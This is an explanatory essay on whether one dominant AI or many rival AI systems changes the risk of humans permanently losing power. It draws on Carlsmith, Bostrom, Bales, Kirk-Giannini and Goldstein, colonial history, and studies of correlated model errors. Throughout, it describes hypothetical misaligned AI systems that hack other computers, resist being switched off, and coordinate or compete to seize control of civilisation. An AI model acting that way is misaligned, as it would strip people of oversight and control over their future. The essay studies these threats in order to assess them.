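# One dominant AI or many: whether the division of power among AI systems matters for human disempowerment

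## What do "unipolar", "multipolar" and "human disempowerment" mean?

In research on artificial intelligence (AI) risk, polarity is the number of independent centres of power in a world with very capable AI systems. A unipolar outcome has one centre, which might be a single AI system or a group that acts as a unit. A multipolar outcome has several, none of which can dominate the rest. The distinction matters to people who fear that AI systems will seek power nobody meant them to have, and that humans will permanently lose control of their future as a result. Joe Carlsmith (2021) holds in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the central danger is the same whether one AI system ends up in power or many do. Other philosophers think people would be safer among many rival systems than under one.

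Both sides rely on a few terms that are hard to define. "Power" has at least two meanings and "disempowerment" at least three, and it is not obvious how to count centres of power when the actors are computer programs.

### Power and misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith, who wrote his report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Money is the obvious example, since charities and smugglers can both use it. Computing hardware, factories, political influence and survival also count. He suggests thinking of power as a set of options, because an agent with more options is more likely to have one that achieves its goal.

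Carlsmith calls an AI system's unintended behaviour misaligned when it results from a problem with the system's objectives rather than from incompetence. A trading system that tries to make money but misjudges a share price is merely incompetent. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. Misaligned behaviour need not involve seeking power. For example, a system meant to supply electricity to two towns might supply only one during certain storms because of a flaw in its objectives. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain power or keep control of the grid. Misaligned power-seeking means gaining or keeping power in ways the designers did not intend, because of a problem with the system's objectives. The electricity system would be doing this if it broke into other computers to improve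 its planning, or resisted engineers who tried to disconnect it. Carlsmith thinks this is the most dangerous kind of failure, because a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows and will not resist when people intervene.

On this definition a system that seizes power because its owner told it to is not misaligned at all. The owner is the problem.

Philosophers dispute whether AI systems will seek power on a dangerous scale. David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading arguments do not establish that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, even if they would find power useful. The question of polarity is pressing only if some AI systems will seek power on that scale, and what follows assumes that some will.

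### One pole or many

The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" owe most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a world order in which a single agency, the singleton, makes decisions at the highest level. A singleton can stop any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify.

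In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked how AI might produce one. Katja Grace summarises his answer in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. It depends on what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take control of the world. Whether a project gets one depends on how far its capability is ahead of everyone else's, which depends in turn on how fast AI improves. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI improves slowly, a lead of a few months gives little advantage. If it improves quickly, and ever more quickly, during take-off (the passage of frontier AI from a moderately advanced level to a much higher and riskier one), the runner-up may have begun its own take-off and still be far less capable when the leader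 completes its own. The gap narrows if ideas leak, or if governments regulate the leader or confiscate its gains.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that its holder may choose not to use. Readers of Grace's summary argued over whether the United States had one in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace added that even if a country that size could have taken over this way, any small group inside it would have found it hard to do so.

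Great capability does not amount to such a lead either. Grace points out that an AI program could lack a decisive strategic advantage even if all its running instances were together worth more, economically, than everything humans can do. The instances might, for example, be working for thousands of owners with opposed aims.

*Superintelligence 17*, a later part of the same reading group, describes the counterpart, a multipolar scenario, in which no single agent takes over the world. This may happen on its own, or people may arrange it deliberately for safety. Forecasting is harder in this scenario because it requires knowing how the agents will interact as well as what each of them wants.

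Carlsmith describes a multipolar world more specifically, as one where many systems of comparable capability compete in some matters and cooperate in others. This excludes a world where one AI system holds two-fifths of the power and has a thousand small rivals, even though that system has not taken over. It seems best to use "multipolar" for outcomes where several actors hold comparable power and none can dominate the rest, and "unipolar" for outcomes where one system, or one group acting as a unit, holds more power than everyone else combined and nobody can displace it. Some possible worlds, including the example above, fit neither term.

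### Why poles are hard to count

Counting great powers is at least familiar, because countries have borders and governments. AI systems have neither, and Adam Bales concedes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that it is unclear how to tell one AI system from another, and hence how to count them. He can leave the question open because he mostly asks what happens to humans if AI systems in general gain power, but anyone who thinks the number of poles makes a difference has to answer it.

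Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, counts AI actors by the sets of values behind them rather than by the number of copies running. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running one to three of its smartest AIs in a million copies, and concluded that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. Carlsmith gives this way of counting some support by noting that copies may share information and coordinate much more effectively than human groups do.

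But copies of the same model may not share a goal. One copy may work for a bank and another for the bank's competitor, each with its own instructions and its own memory of past work. If each copy pursues its own survival or its own employer's profit, a million identically trained copies will have many different goals. The copies form one pole only if they aim for the same state of the world and can act together to bring it about. Whether future models will meet both conditions is an empirical question, and Kokotajlo assumes an answer by counting ten.

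When one developer has two different models, the number of poles can change if it loses control of them. As long as the developer can retrain either model or switch it off, the company is the pole. Once it controls neither, the number of poles depends on the models' own goals. Kokotajlo's way of counting would make them two minds. However, they will probably have learned from much the same data by much the same methods. Carlsmith observes that the safety-relevant properties of AI systems can be correlated even when their developers do not coordinate, and the correlation is likely to be stronger within a single company. But two models can share a flaw without sharing a goal. If both have learned to hoard computing power, for example, they would compete for it.

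The hardest case to classify is a pair of rival AI systems, from different developers and with different goals, that are roughly equal in strength and have made an agreement neither can profitably break. They count as two by developer and by goal, but they may form one singleton under Bostrom's definition, which allows a singleton to contain a wide variety of independent agents with separate goals, as a liberal democracy does. A singleton can even grow out of a self-enforcing code that requires its followers to favour one another, which gives outsiders a reason to join. Bostrom's condition is that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the global level.

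Whether AI systems that reach an agreement count as one pole or several therefore depends on what the agreement covers. Two systems with a non-aggression pact are still two poles, and they will go on competing for everything the pact leaves out. If the agreement divides the world's resources between them and bars newcomers, they are one pole to anyone outside it. Bales mentions a more extreme version, in which a coalition of systems signs a binding contract to seize control of civilisation and then use it for the goals of every member. From a human point of view, that world would have a single ruler, even though it contained many AI systems with many goals. Bales thinks this scenario relies on strong assumptions about how powerful and how well coordinated the systems would be.

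In all of these cases, the number of poles seems to depend on which actors can decide independently of each other. Two actors are separate poles to the extent that each might have reason to act against the other and could survive doing so. This is a matter of degree, and the number of poles can change when an agreement lapses or a developer loses control of a model.

### Three ways for humans to lose power

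Bales mainly discusses what humans would lose, and he begins by distinguishing two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the ability to take a broad range of actions. A farmer alone on good land has a fair amount of power-to but no power-over.

Power-over is not always bad for the people under it. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training regime and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' good. He calls illegitimate power over people domination. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though one plausible sign is that the holder can use it against the interests of the people under it. On some accounts, the ability to control people counts as domination even if no one ever uses it. Bales thinks AI systems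 in charge of armies and economies would plausibly dominate humans in that sense, so he concentrates on the less settled question of whether they would actively exercise such power.

Incapacitation, his next form of disempowerment, is a loss of power-to. People are incapacitated when they can no longer build a good life for themselves, which includes finding food and shelter, forming social connections and doing something they consider meaningful. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses influence over the decisions that shape the course of civilisation.

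The three do not always occur together. An AI system might grow rich and hire people on good terms, so that they could live well even if its power over them was illegitimate. A system that took nearly all the world's resources would incapacitate people without commanding anyone. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody on Earth is under orders, and life there may be very good, but humans have lost any say in what happens on the largest scale. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, since the answer depends partly on how bad one thinks it is.

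Bales uses these distinctions to show that humans will not necessarily lose power if AI systems gain it. The argument that they must, because one party's gain in power is always another's loss, uses "power" in two senses. Power-over is always held over somebody, who loses if it amounts to domination. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, and the kind that helps is power-to, which one party can gain without another losing. For example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer may grow rich and so become able to do more, and her patients also become able to do more because they are healthy.

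The argument that humans will lose power if AI systems gain it needs a further premise, and Bales considers two. One is that AI systems will want power over humans in particular, either to use their labour or to prevent them from shutting the systems down or building competitors. This motive is strongest at middling levels of capability, because a very weak system could not control people and a sufficiently strong one would neither need their work nor fear their resistance. Even a system in between might do better by trading with people than by coercing them.

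The other premise is that AI systems will gain or use their power-to at human expense. A new mining technique can leave everyone with more metal, but theft and buying up scarce land leave others with less. A system might also use its power to remake the world in ways that are bad for people. How far this would go depends on the scope of the system's goals. A system that only has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute has no use for vast resources, whereas one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, may find a use for almost anything. Bales regards it as an open question whether AI systems will have such broad goals. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is notably weaker if they do not, and that the existing arguments for expecting such goals are speculative.

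This conclusion is less certain when there are many AI systems, because systems with modest goals might each take a little and together leave too little for humans. Bales raises this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside, and says elsewhere that interactions among many systems would need a separate paper. He therefore shows what humans could lose, but says much less about whether they would lose it sooner to one system or to several.

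That dispute is mainly about disenfranchisement. "Human disempowerment" there means that nearly all humans permanently and collectively lose their influence over how civilisation develops. This is close to Bales's notion but not identical. If one man ruled the world through obedient AI systems, nearly everyone would have lost their influence, but humanity in Bales's sense would still have some through him.

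Disenfranchisement is at issue when we ask whether rival AIs would check one another or combine, what makes a bid for power succeed, and whether society can correct failures in time. Trade, law and alliances also bear on domination and incapacitation, since people with property and some bargaining power might live comfortably without any say in where civilisation goes. Competition that pushes humans aside without any seizure of power threatens disenfranchisement first. It could also incapacitate people if cheap machine substitutes drove wages below what a person needs to live on, a possibility Bostrom takes seriously in his book. Where people rather than AIs hold the power, the main worry is that a few will dominate the many.

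## Why might it not matter how AIs divide power among themselves?

If humans permanently lose their influence over the future, it may be little comfort to them that the AI systems now holding it are rivals. Carlsmith makes this point in his 2021 report, where he discusses how misaligned AI systems would compete for power with people and with one another. Earlier writing on AI risk often assumed that the threat was a single system that would come to dominate the world, perhaps after a very rapid take-off. In Carlsmith's experience, some people inferred that there was no serious risk without a take-off of that kind. He disagrees, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

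1. The catastrophe to avoid is one in which nearly all humans permanently and collectively lose power to AI systems, without anyone having intended it.
2. Many misaligned AI systems of comparable capability could bring this about while competing and cooperating among themselves, as a single dominant system could.
3. So a multipolar outcome can be a catastrophe of the same kind as a unipolar one.
4. So learning whether the outcome will be unipolar or multipolar does not settle how high the risk is.

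The conclusion follows, but it is modest. Even if everything in the argument is true, polarity could help predict human disempowerment the way smoking helps predict lung cancer. Knowing whether someone smokes doesn't settle whether they will get lung cancer, since some non-smokers get it too, but it is still one of the most useful things to know about them.

Even if humans lose power either way, the number of AI systems that take it might affect how bad the result is. Carlsmith puts the probability that unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (an event that drastically reduces how good the future can be) at 95%, but says he has not thought about this very much. He allows that people will see less of a loss if they are optimistic about what the AI systems would do with the world, for example because the systems might be partly aligned with human values. It may be easier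 to be optimistic about many systems than about one, since some of the many might care about the right things. But many systems could also fight ruinous wars.

### When the human position becomes tenuous

Most of the weight in the argument rests on the claim that many systems could disempower humanity between them. Carlsmith supports it by describing a situation in which he would worry however take-off had gone. He has in mind AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith thinks the human position would be "tenuous" if two conditions held:

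- Nearly all of the most capable of these systems seek power in misaligned ways.
- These misaligned systems drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

This argument requires both that nearly all of the leading AI systems are misaligned and that AI systems run most of the economy. If the misaligned systems had little part in running laboratories, factories or banks, people would still control most of what the systems need, and could manage without them. If many of the systems were aligned, the misaligned ones would face capable opponents on the human side.

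A single system could satisfy both conditions, and so could a thousand. But the conditions may not be equally likely to hold in each case. If there is only one leading system, a single failure is enough to make nearly all of the leading systems misaligned, whereas if there are ten, it takes about ten failures.

Having more leading AI systems makes it less likely that all of them are misaligned, but how much less depends on whether their failures have a common cause. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 40% chance of being misaligned. If there are ten systems and they fail independently, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten thousand. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the industry's standard training method always produces misaligned systems, and that if it doesn't, each system has a separate one-in-seven chance of being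 misaligned. Each system still has a 40% chance of being misaligned, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4. But the chance that all ten are misaligned is now almost exactly 30%, only a quarter lower than with a single system, because most of the risk comes from a shared flaw.

Carlsmith seems to have something like the shared flaw in mind. In his example, nearly all the leading systems might come to seek power because developers widely struggle to find alignment methods that keep working as systems become more capable and that don't put the developers who use them at a competitive disadvantage. If nobody has such a method, having more developers does not help much. It would help more if they tried very different methods and at least one worked.

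More systems also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If ten systems each have an independent 40% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is over 99%. Carlsmith lists the number of actors able to take risks among the basic causes of the problem. These actors will vary in caution, and those who take fewer precautions put competitive pressure on the rest. A world with many developers may therefore be more likely to have some misaligned power-seeking, but less likely to have nearly all of the leading systems engaged in it. These effects work in opposite directions, and the two conditions don't establish which is larger.

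### What Carlsmith does and does not claim

In the same passage, Carlsmith writes that what matters is whether humans still have a share of power. It is easy to read more into this than he says. He might mean that the definition of the catastrophe doesn't depend on how AIs divide power among themselves, or that the division makes little difference once nearly all of the leading systems are misaligned and control most growth. He might also mean that the division doesn't affect the probability of catastrophe at all, which is a much stronger claim.

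He says that the definition of a catastrophe does not depend on how many AI systems gain power.

He comes close to asserting that polarity makes little difference once the two conditions hold, since he says the human position would then be tenuous regardless of take-off. He also thinks the ways misaligned systems might gain power, such as hacking, making money and influencing politics, are relevant in roughly similar ways whether there is one such system or many. But humans in a tenuous position have not yet lost, and he adds that competition and cooperation would be more complex with many systems. He also considers cases in which humans cannot undo what misaligned systems have gained, or are unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to do so, and reach a compromise that leaves them with some of the power. He finds such cases easier to imagine in multipolar scenarios. He places little hope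 in them, because he thinks the situation would already be dire and systems with long-term goals would keep trying to increase their share. Still, if compromise is more likely with many systems than with one, polarity makes some difference even after both conditions are met.

Several of Carlsmith's claims suggest that the probability of catastrophe could depend on whether one AI system or many hold power, and he does not assert otherwise. He thinks the speed and concentration of take-off can make an important difference to the risk, partly because a fast take-off leaves society less time for correction, though the risk can be serious even if take-off is neither fast nor concentrated. He also thinks the success of a bid for power depends partly on the opposition it meets, including opposition from other misaligned systems.

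*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, suggests that multipolar scenarios tend to be safer than unipolar ones. This claim is compatible with Carlsmith's definition of the catastrophe. Any disagreement with him would be about how much the number of systems changes the probability of catastrophe, which he says fairly little about in his report.

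### How likely he thinks disempowerment is

The probabilities in Carlsmith's report do not fill this gap. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it. The fifth step is the relevant one here. He estimated a 40% chance that misaligned power-seeking would go on to permanently disempower nearly all humans if it had already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying all six estimates gave an overall probability of catastrophe of about 5%.

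In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, so the 40% should not be taken as his current view of that step. Even in 2021 he called the numbers unstable, and when he tried lower and higher values for each step, the overall result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He still seemed concerned in late 2025, when he wrote in a post on leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic that he was "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misalignment than the typical view there. That is a comparison with his colleagues, not a new estimate.

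The 40% covers unipolar and multipolar scenarios together. Carlsmith worded this step to cover the power-seeking of all misaligned systems in aggregate, which fits his view that the catastrophe can come from one system or many. The figure is therefore an average over both kinds of scenario, weighted by how likely each is, and someone could accept it whether or not they think polarity matters. Suppose the two kinds are equally likely at that point. If disempowerment had a 40% chance in each, the average would be 40% and polarity would make no difference to this step. If the chance were 60% with one dominant system and 20% with many rivals, the average would still be 40%, but polarity would matter a great deal.

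### Carlsmith's restatement in 2025

Carlsmith returned to the subject in a series of essays that began in February 2025. The introduction, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes a future in which multiple superintelligent AI agents are the dominant actors on the planet. In the first full essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he prefers the phrase "loss of control" to "AI takeover" because a takeover suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AI systems with different motivations might instead each begin to act against their developers' and users' intentions without a common plan, and go on fighting and trading with one another, with humans and with better-behaved AI systems. Together, they could still end up with all the power.

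He also replies to people who take comfort in thinking that AI systems will balance each other or find it too hard to coordinate. He doubts this, but says that it would not be enough even if it were true. This is a somewhat sharper version of his 2021 argument. He denies that a balance of power guarantees human safety, but he could still think that it makes people safer.

In the next essay in the series, Carlsmith is more explicit that the number of systems affects how likely humans are to lose power. A story in which one AI system takes over needs a reason why that system is misaligned and able to succeed. A story in which humans lose power to many systems needs a reason why all the relevant systems are misaligned. If they act together, it also needs reasons why they can coordinate, why a deal is worthwhile for each of them even though they must divide the gains, and why they exclude humans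 when they could have included some. If they act separately, it needs a reason why they all turn against people within the same period, since a long interval would give people time to deal with one before the next began.

Each of these requirements makes the story less likely, other things being equal, but some may be easier to meet than they appear. Carlsmith suggests that a war or a natural disaster could weaken society enough to tempt many systems at once. One system's bid for power might also prompt others to join, either because they hope to share the gains or because they expect to be worse off if the first system is caught.

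The number of powerful AI systems also affects each one's incentive to try to take over. Carlsmith points out that a system with a decisive strategic advantage has little reason to worry about the consequences of failure, while a system with strong rivals does have to worry and might prefer to go on doing its job. He thinks people may well be able to avoid building a system with that kind of advantage, but his optimism depends on other powerful AI systems helping to restrain it. On his account, having several strong systems removes the danger that one could take over alone, but people would still be in serious trouble if the systems joined forces, or if each stopped working for the humans it was meant to serve. He suspects that this second danger is harder to avoid.

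By 2025, Carlsmith seems to have rejected the claim that how AIs divide power among themselves has no effect on the probability of catastrophe, but he had not quantified the effect.

### Chimpanzees

Carlsmith supports his argument with the example of chimpanzees, which are powerless compared with humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. In 2025 he made a similar point about species in general, noting that humans became dominant without any human group coordinating to take over.

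Chimpanzees lost power to many human groups, which shows that a group can lose power without a single ruler taking it. Their case is weaker evidence about whether the number of rulers makes a difference, because there has never been a single world government to compare with. Such a government might have protected their forests, or it might have cleared them faster.

Carlsmith has his own doubts about comparing humans with chimpanzees, though he raises them about a different argument. Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so we should be wary of building anything more intelligent than ourselves. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. It is also debatable whether intelligence, even including the culture and technology humans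 have accumulated, best explains human control over other species. A lone human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will be able to control much of how they build AI systems.

These doubts mostly concern whether AI systems will become powerful and misaligned. For example, if people can shape the systems' goals, it is less likely that nearly all of the leading systems will be misaligned. The doubts do little to undermine the point about polarity, which assumes that the systems are already seeking power.

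Another difference, which does bear on polarity, is that chimpanzees cannot bargain. They can't sign a treaty, offer one human country their help against another, or threaten to change sides, so rivalry among humans has never been of any use to them. Humans facing several rival AI systems would at least understand that the systems were rivals, and could try to exploit that rivalry. The chimpanzee example suggests that the number of powers makes little difference to a group that cannot bargain with any of them. Human history is a better guide to whether the number matters when a group can bargain.

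### Colonial empires and the peoples between them

Writers on AI risk sometimes compare humanity's prospects with those of the peoples whom European empires colonised. Rivalries among the Europeans did not save most of these peoples, even though they could negotiate and often understood the rivalries very well. Britain and France fought each other repeatedly until 1815, but in 1860 their troops entered Beijing together. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state had a seat. In 1900 eight powers sent soldiers to China to put down the Boxer uprising, though several of them were at war with each other fourteen years later.

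The European balance of power usually didn't protect countries in Africa and Asia. Rivals can keep competing while making agreements at someone else's expense, and they need little trust in each other to do so. This supports Carlsmith's view that a balance of power guarantees nothing to those outside it.

However, human disempowerment is permanent by definition, and most of the colonised did not lose power permanently. Most colonies became independent within a few decades of 1945, partly because two world wars between the great powers had weakened the European empires. Rivalry among the powerful therefore probably helped to end colonisation, although it had not prevented it. The colonised also remained numerous, and the empires had depended on their labour and taxes. AI systems that can do the work themselves might not need humans in the same way.

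Some peoples also used a rivalry to their advantage while it lasted. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, lived in what is now upstate New York, between the French colony on the St Lawrence River and the English colonies to the south and east. By the end of the seventeenth century they had suffered heavily in wars with the French and their native allies. In the summer of 1701 they made peace at Montreal and promised to stay neutral in future wars between France and England. During the same weeks, other envoys renewed the Confederacy's friendship with the English in Albany. The historian Daniel Richter, in *The Ordeal of the Longhouse* (1992), traces this policy to the interplay of pro-French, pro-English and neutralist factions within the Confederacy.

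It worked reasonably well for about half a century. Each empire gave presents and kept up trade because neither wanted the Confederacy to ally with the other. Neutrality was never complete, since the Mohawks in particular often fought on the British side, and it did not stop outsiders from moving in. In the 1720s the French built a stone fort at Niagara and the British built one at Oswego. But the Haudenosaunee kept their own government and most of their land when many of their neighbours near the coast had lost both.

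The policy failed when one of the empires left the region. In 1759, as Britain began to win the war, hundreds of Haudenosaunee warriors joined the British expedition that captured Fort Niagara. Montreal surrendered the next year, and in 1763 France gave up its claims on the North American mainland. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back the customary presents, since the Confederacy could no longer threaten to side with the French. Rivalry returned with the American Revolution, but this time it split the Confederacy. Most of the Oneidas supported the Americans, while most of the other nations supported Britain. At the peace of 1783, Britain handed the Haudenosaunee homelands to the United States without consulting the Haudenosaunee.

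The Haudenosaunee did better with two empires nearby than with one, and their position worsened soon after the number fell. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that polarity has no effect on whether a weaker group keeps its power. But it is a weak objection to Carlsmith's claim about what happens once his two conditions hold. In 1701 neither empire could control the interior of the continent, and both wanted help from people who knew the country and could fight in it. AI systems that already drove most of the world's economic and scientific growth might have little use for human allies. The Haudenosaunee also had no influence over whether France would stay in North America, and sixty years of autonomy falls far short of a permanent share of power.

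## Are humans safer with many AIs than with one?

The Haudenosaunee could play two empires off against each other, but neither empire shared their aims. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans might be better off with AI systems, because a large population of them would probably include some with human values. This is their main reason for thinking that multipolar outcomes tend to be safer. They give it in a short section of *The Polarity Problem* and call their conclusion tentative. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* (2023), a news page for the programme in which they wrote the paper, dates the draft to May 2023. They may never have published it, since it was not on Goldstein's publication list at PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, in June 2026.

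### A one-in-ten chance of alignment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. AGIs, as they define them, have broad abilities, plan strategically and seek power, even when aligned. In a unipolar outcome, one AGI defeats all the others, and there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. In a multipolar outcome with a large population of AGIs, about a tenth are aligned and can advocate for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would be more likely to survive with a tenth of the powerful systems on their side than with a 90% chance of having none.

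They add that humans might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do, even if most AGIs are misaligned. But the thought experiment relies on the aligned minority, which they say must reach a "critical mass", without saying how large that is.

The size matters a lot, because nine-tenths of the systems in the example are misaligned. If those systems also ran most of the economy, humans would be close to the position Carlsmith calls tenuous. That may still be better than a 10% chance of a good ruler, but humans would depend heavily on a small aligned minority.

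The 10% chance that a single ruler is aligned is also questionable, because the ruler has beaten all the other systems and so is not a random member of the population. If building a system safely makes it less capable (the alignment tax), or if aligned systems are reluctant to attack their rivals, the winner is less likely to be aligned than the average system. But the leading developer may have the most money and staff to spend on alignment. It is unclear which effect is larger, and a thought experiment can reasonably ignore both.

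### How many aligned systems would be enough?

Suppose there are ten AI systems of equal strength, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one is aligned. The chance that at least two are aligned is about 26%, and the chance that at least three are aligned is only about 7%.

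So humans are safer with ten AI systems than with one if one or two aligned systems are enough to protect them. If protecting them takes three, they are slightly safer with a single dominant AI.

Adding more AI systems doesn't necessarily make humans safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that safety might keep increasing with the number of AGIs, which is plausible if humans need a fixed number of allies. But if humans need a fixed share of the systems on their side, adding more can reduce their chances, because the aligned share becomes more likely to be close to its expected value, which may be too low. Suppose each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, and humans need a fifth of the systems. With ten systems they need two, and the chance of getting them is 26%. With a hundred they need twenty, and the chance is about 0.2%. If humans need only a twentieth,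 a hundred systems give them a 98% chance.

The case for many systems is much stronger if alignment is easier. If each system independently has a 50% chance of being aligned, there is about a 95% chance that at least three out of ten will be, compared with a 50% chance that a single ruler will be.

How many aligned systems are enough depends partly on how hard it is to defend against an attack. Most human societies survive their violent criminals because the criminals are outnumbered and one person can usually do only limited damage. If AI systems are similar, a reasonably large group of aligned systems could contain the rest. But if a single misaligned system could kill nearly everyone with an engineered disease, having nine aligned systems out of ten might not save anyone. Humans would then need all ten to be aligned. If each system has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance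 that all ten are is one in ten billion.

The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* favours moving away from the most extreme kind of unipolar outcome. But it lists the spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattack capabilities among the risks of a multipolar world, since many actors could then launch attacks that threaten civilisation.

The number of aligned systems is a crude measure of human safety. One aligned system with half the world's computing power may help humans more than five aligned systems with 1% each. If a tenth of AI systems are aligned and the alignment tax is large, they will hold less than a tenth of the power.

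### When the same flaw affects every system

These figures assume that the systems succeed or fail independently. If every developer instead uses the same alignment method, which has a 10% chance of working, then either all ten systems are aligned or none are, and the chance of at least one aligned system falls to 10%. If there is a 50% chance that a shared cause like this determines every system's outcome, and a 50% chance that the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one aligned system is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 65%, or about 38%.

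The table shows the chance that enough of the ten systems are aligned, depending on how many aligned systems humans need. These chances should be compared with the 10% chance that a single ruling system is aligned.

| Aligned systems needed | Independent failures | Shared cause half the time | Shared cause always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 9% | 10% |
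| 10 | almost 0% | 5% | 10% |

If the same cause determines whether each AI system sides with humans, the systems will tend to all side with them or all fail to. This removes most of the benefit of having several systems if humans need only one or two of them as allies. But if humans need many allies, a shared cause helps, because a method that makes one system an ally will also work on the others.

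### How similar are the mistakes of today's models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how often current language models fail together. It looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one set of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from the wrong answers. On a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

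Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after controlling for which company built them. These findings weaken the hope that competition among the leading companies will produce very different systems.

Some of the agreement may be harmless. The questions that good models get wrong often have a tempting wrong answer, and a few may have a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error.

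Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewing the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. For the applicants who got no interview, applying to 20 firms with different models was therefore not much like having 20 independent chances. Not all of the difference is due to error, since every firm had the same job description and some applicants were presumably a poor fit for it.

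Later studies have found high correlations on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.77, and it stayed about the same without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The study calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". If the models' errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts with this correlation reduces the squared error by only about 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the study cites for people, the reduction would be 53%. That range comes from earlier research, so the comparison with people is rough. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since all sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

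Language models can also make the same mistakes about obscure facts. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on ten features of each of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items. If each model had independently been wrong on a fifth of the items, all four would have been wrong on about five.

Researchers can sometimes identify the flaw that models share. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports on a narrow statistical task in which Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models had to judge in advance how variables would relate to an outcome. Claude's errors correlated with those of each Gemini model at about 0.96 or 0.97, even though different companies built Claude and Gemini. Part of this correlation arose because the models confused a variable's effect on its own with its effect when the other variables are held fixed.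 When the researchers removed that component, the correlations fell on real datasets but persisted in a randomised test.

All of these figures describe models' mistakes rather than their values. Two models may be wrong about the same alphabet because they were trained on the same encyclopaedia, which is little evidence of whether either would resist being switched off. But if similar data and methods produce similar mistakes, they probably have at least some tendency to produce similar alignment failures. It seems reasonable to expect a substantial correlation between models' alignment failures, but 0.77 and the other figures above should not be taken as estimates of it.

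Shared mistakes could also make the aligned systems less useful as allies. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because the grader accepts wrong answers it would have given too. An aligned system might miss a rival's dangerous plan for a similar reason.

### Could aligned and misaligned systems exist side by side?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, expects alignment to be so strongly correlated across AI systems that the thought experiment's mix of aligned and misaligned systems would never come about. In the comments on his post *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, he argues that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular job) only points it at the right task and doesn't change whether it is really trying to do what people want. He also expects many organisations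 to copy what others have done, even when it has known safety problems.

A critic in the same discussion expects AI systems to have similar algorithms but widely varying fine-tuning data, because companies will use AI for very different tasks. The critic thinks alignment depends a good deal on fine-tuning, but still expects most systems to end up similarly aligned because people will work to make them so, not because they share algorithms.

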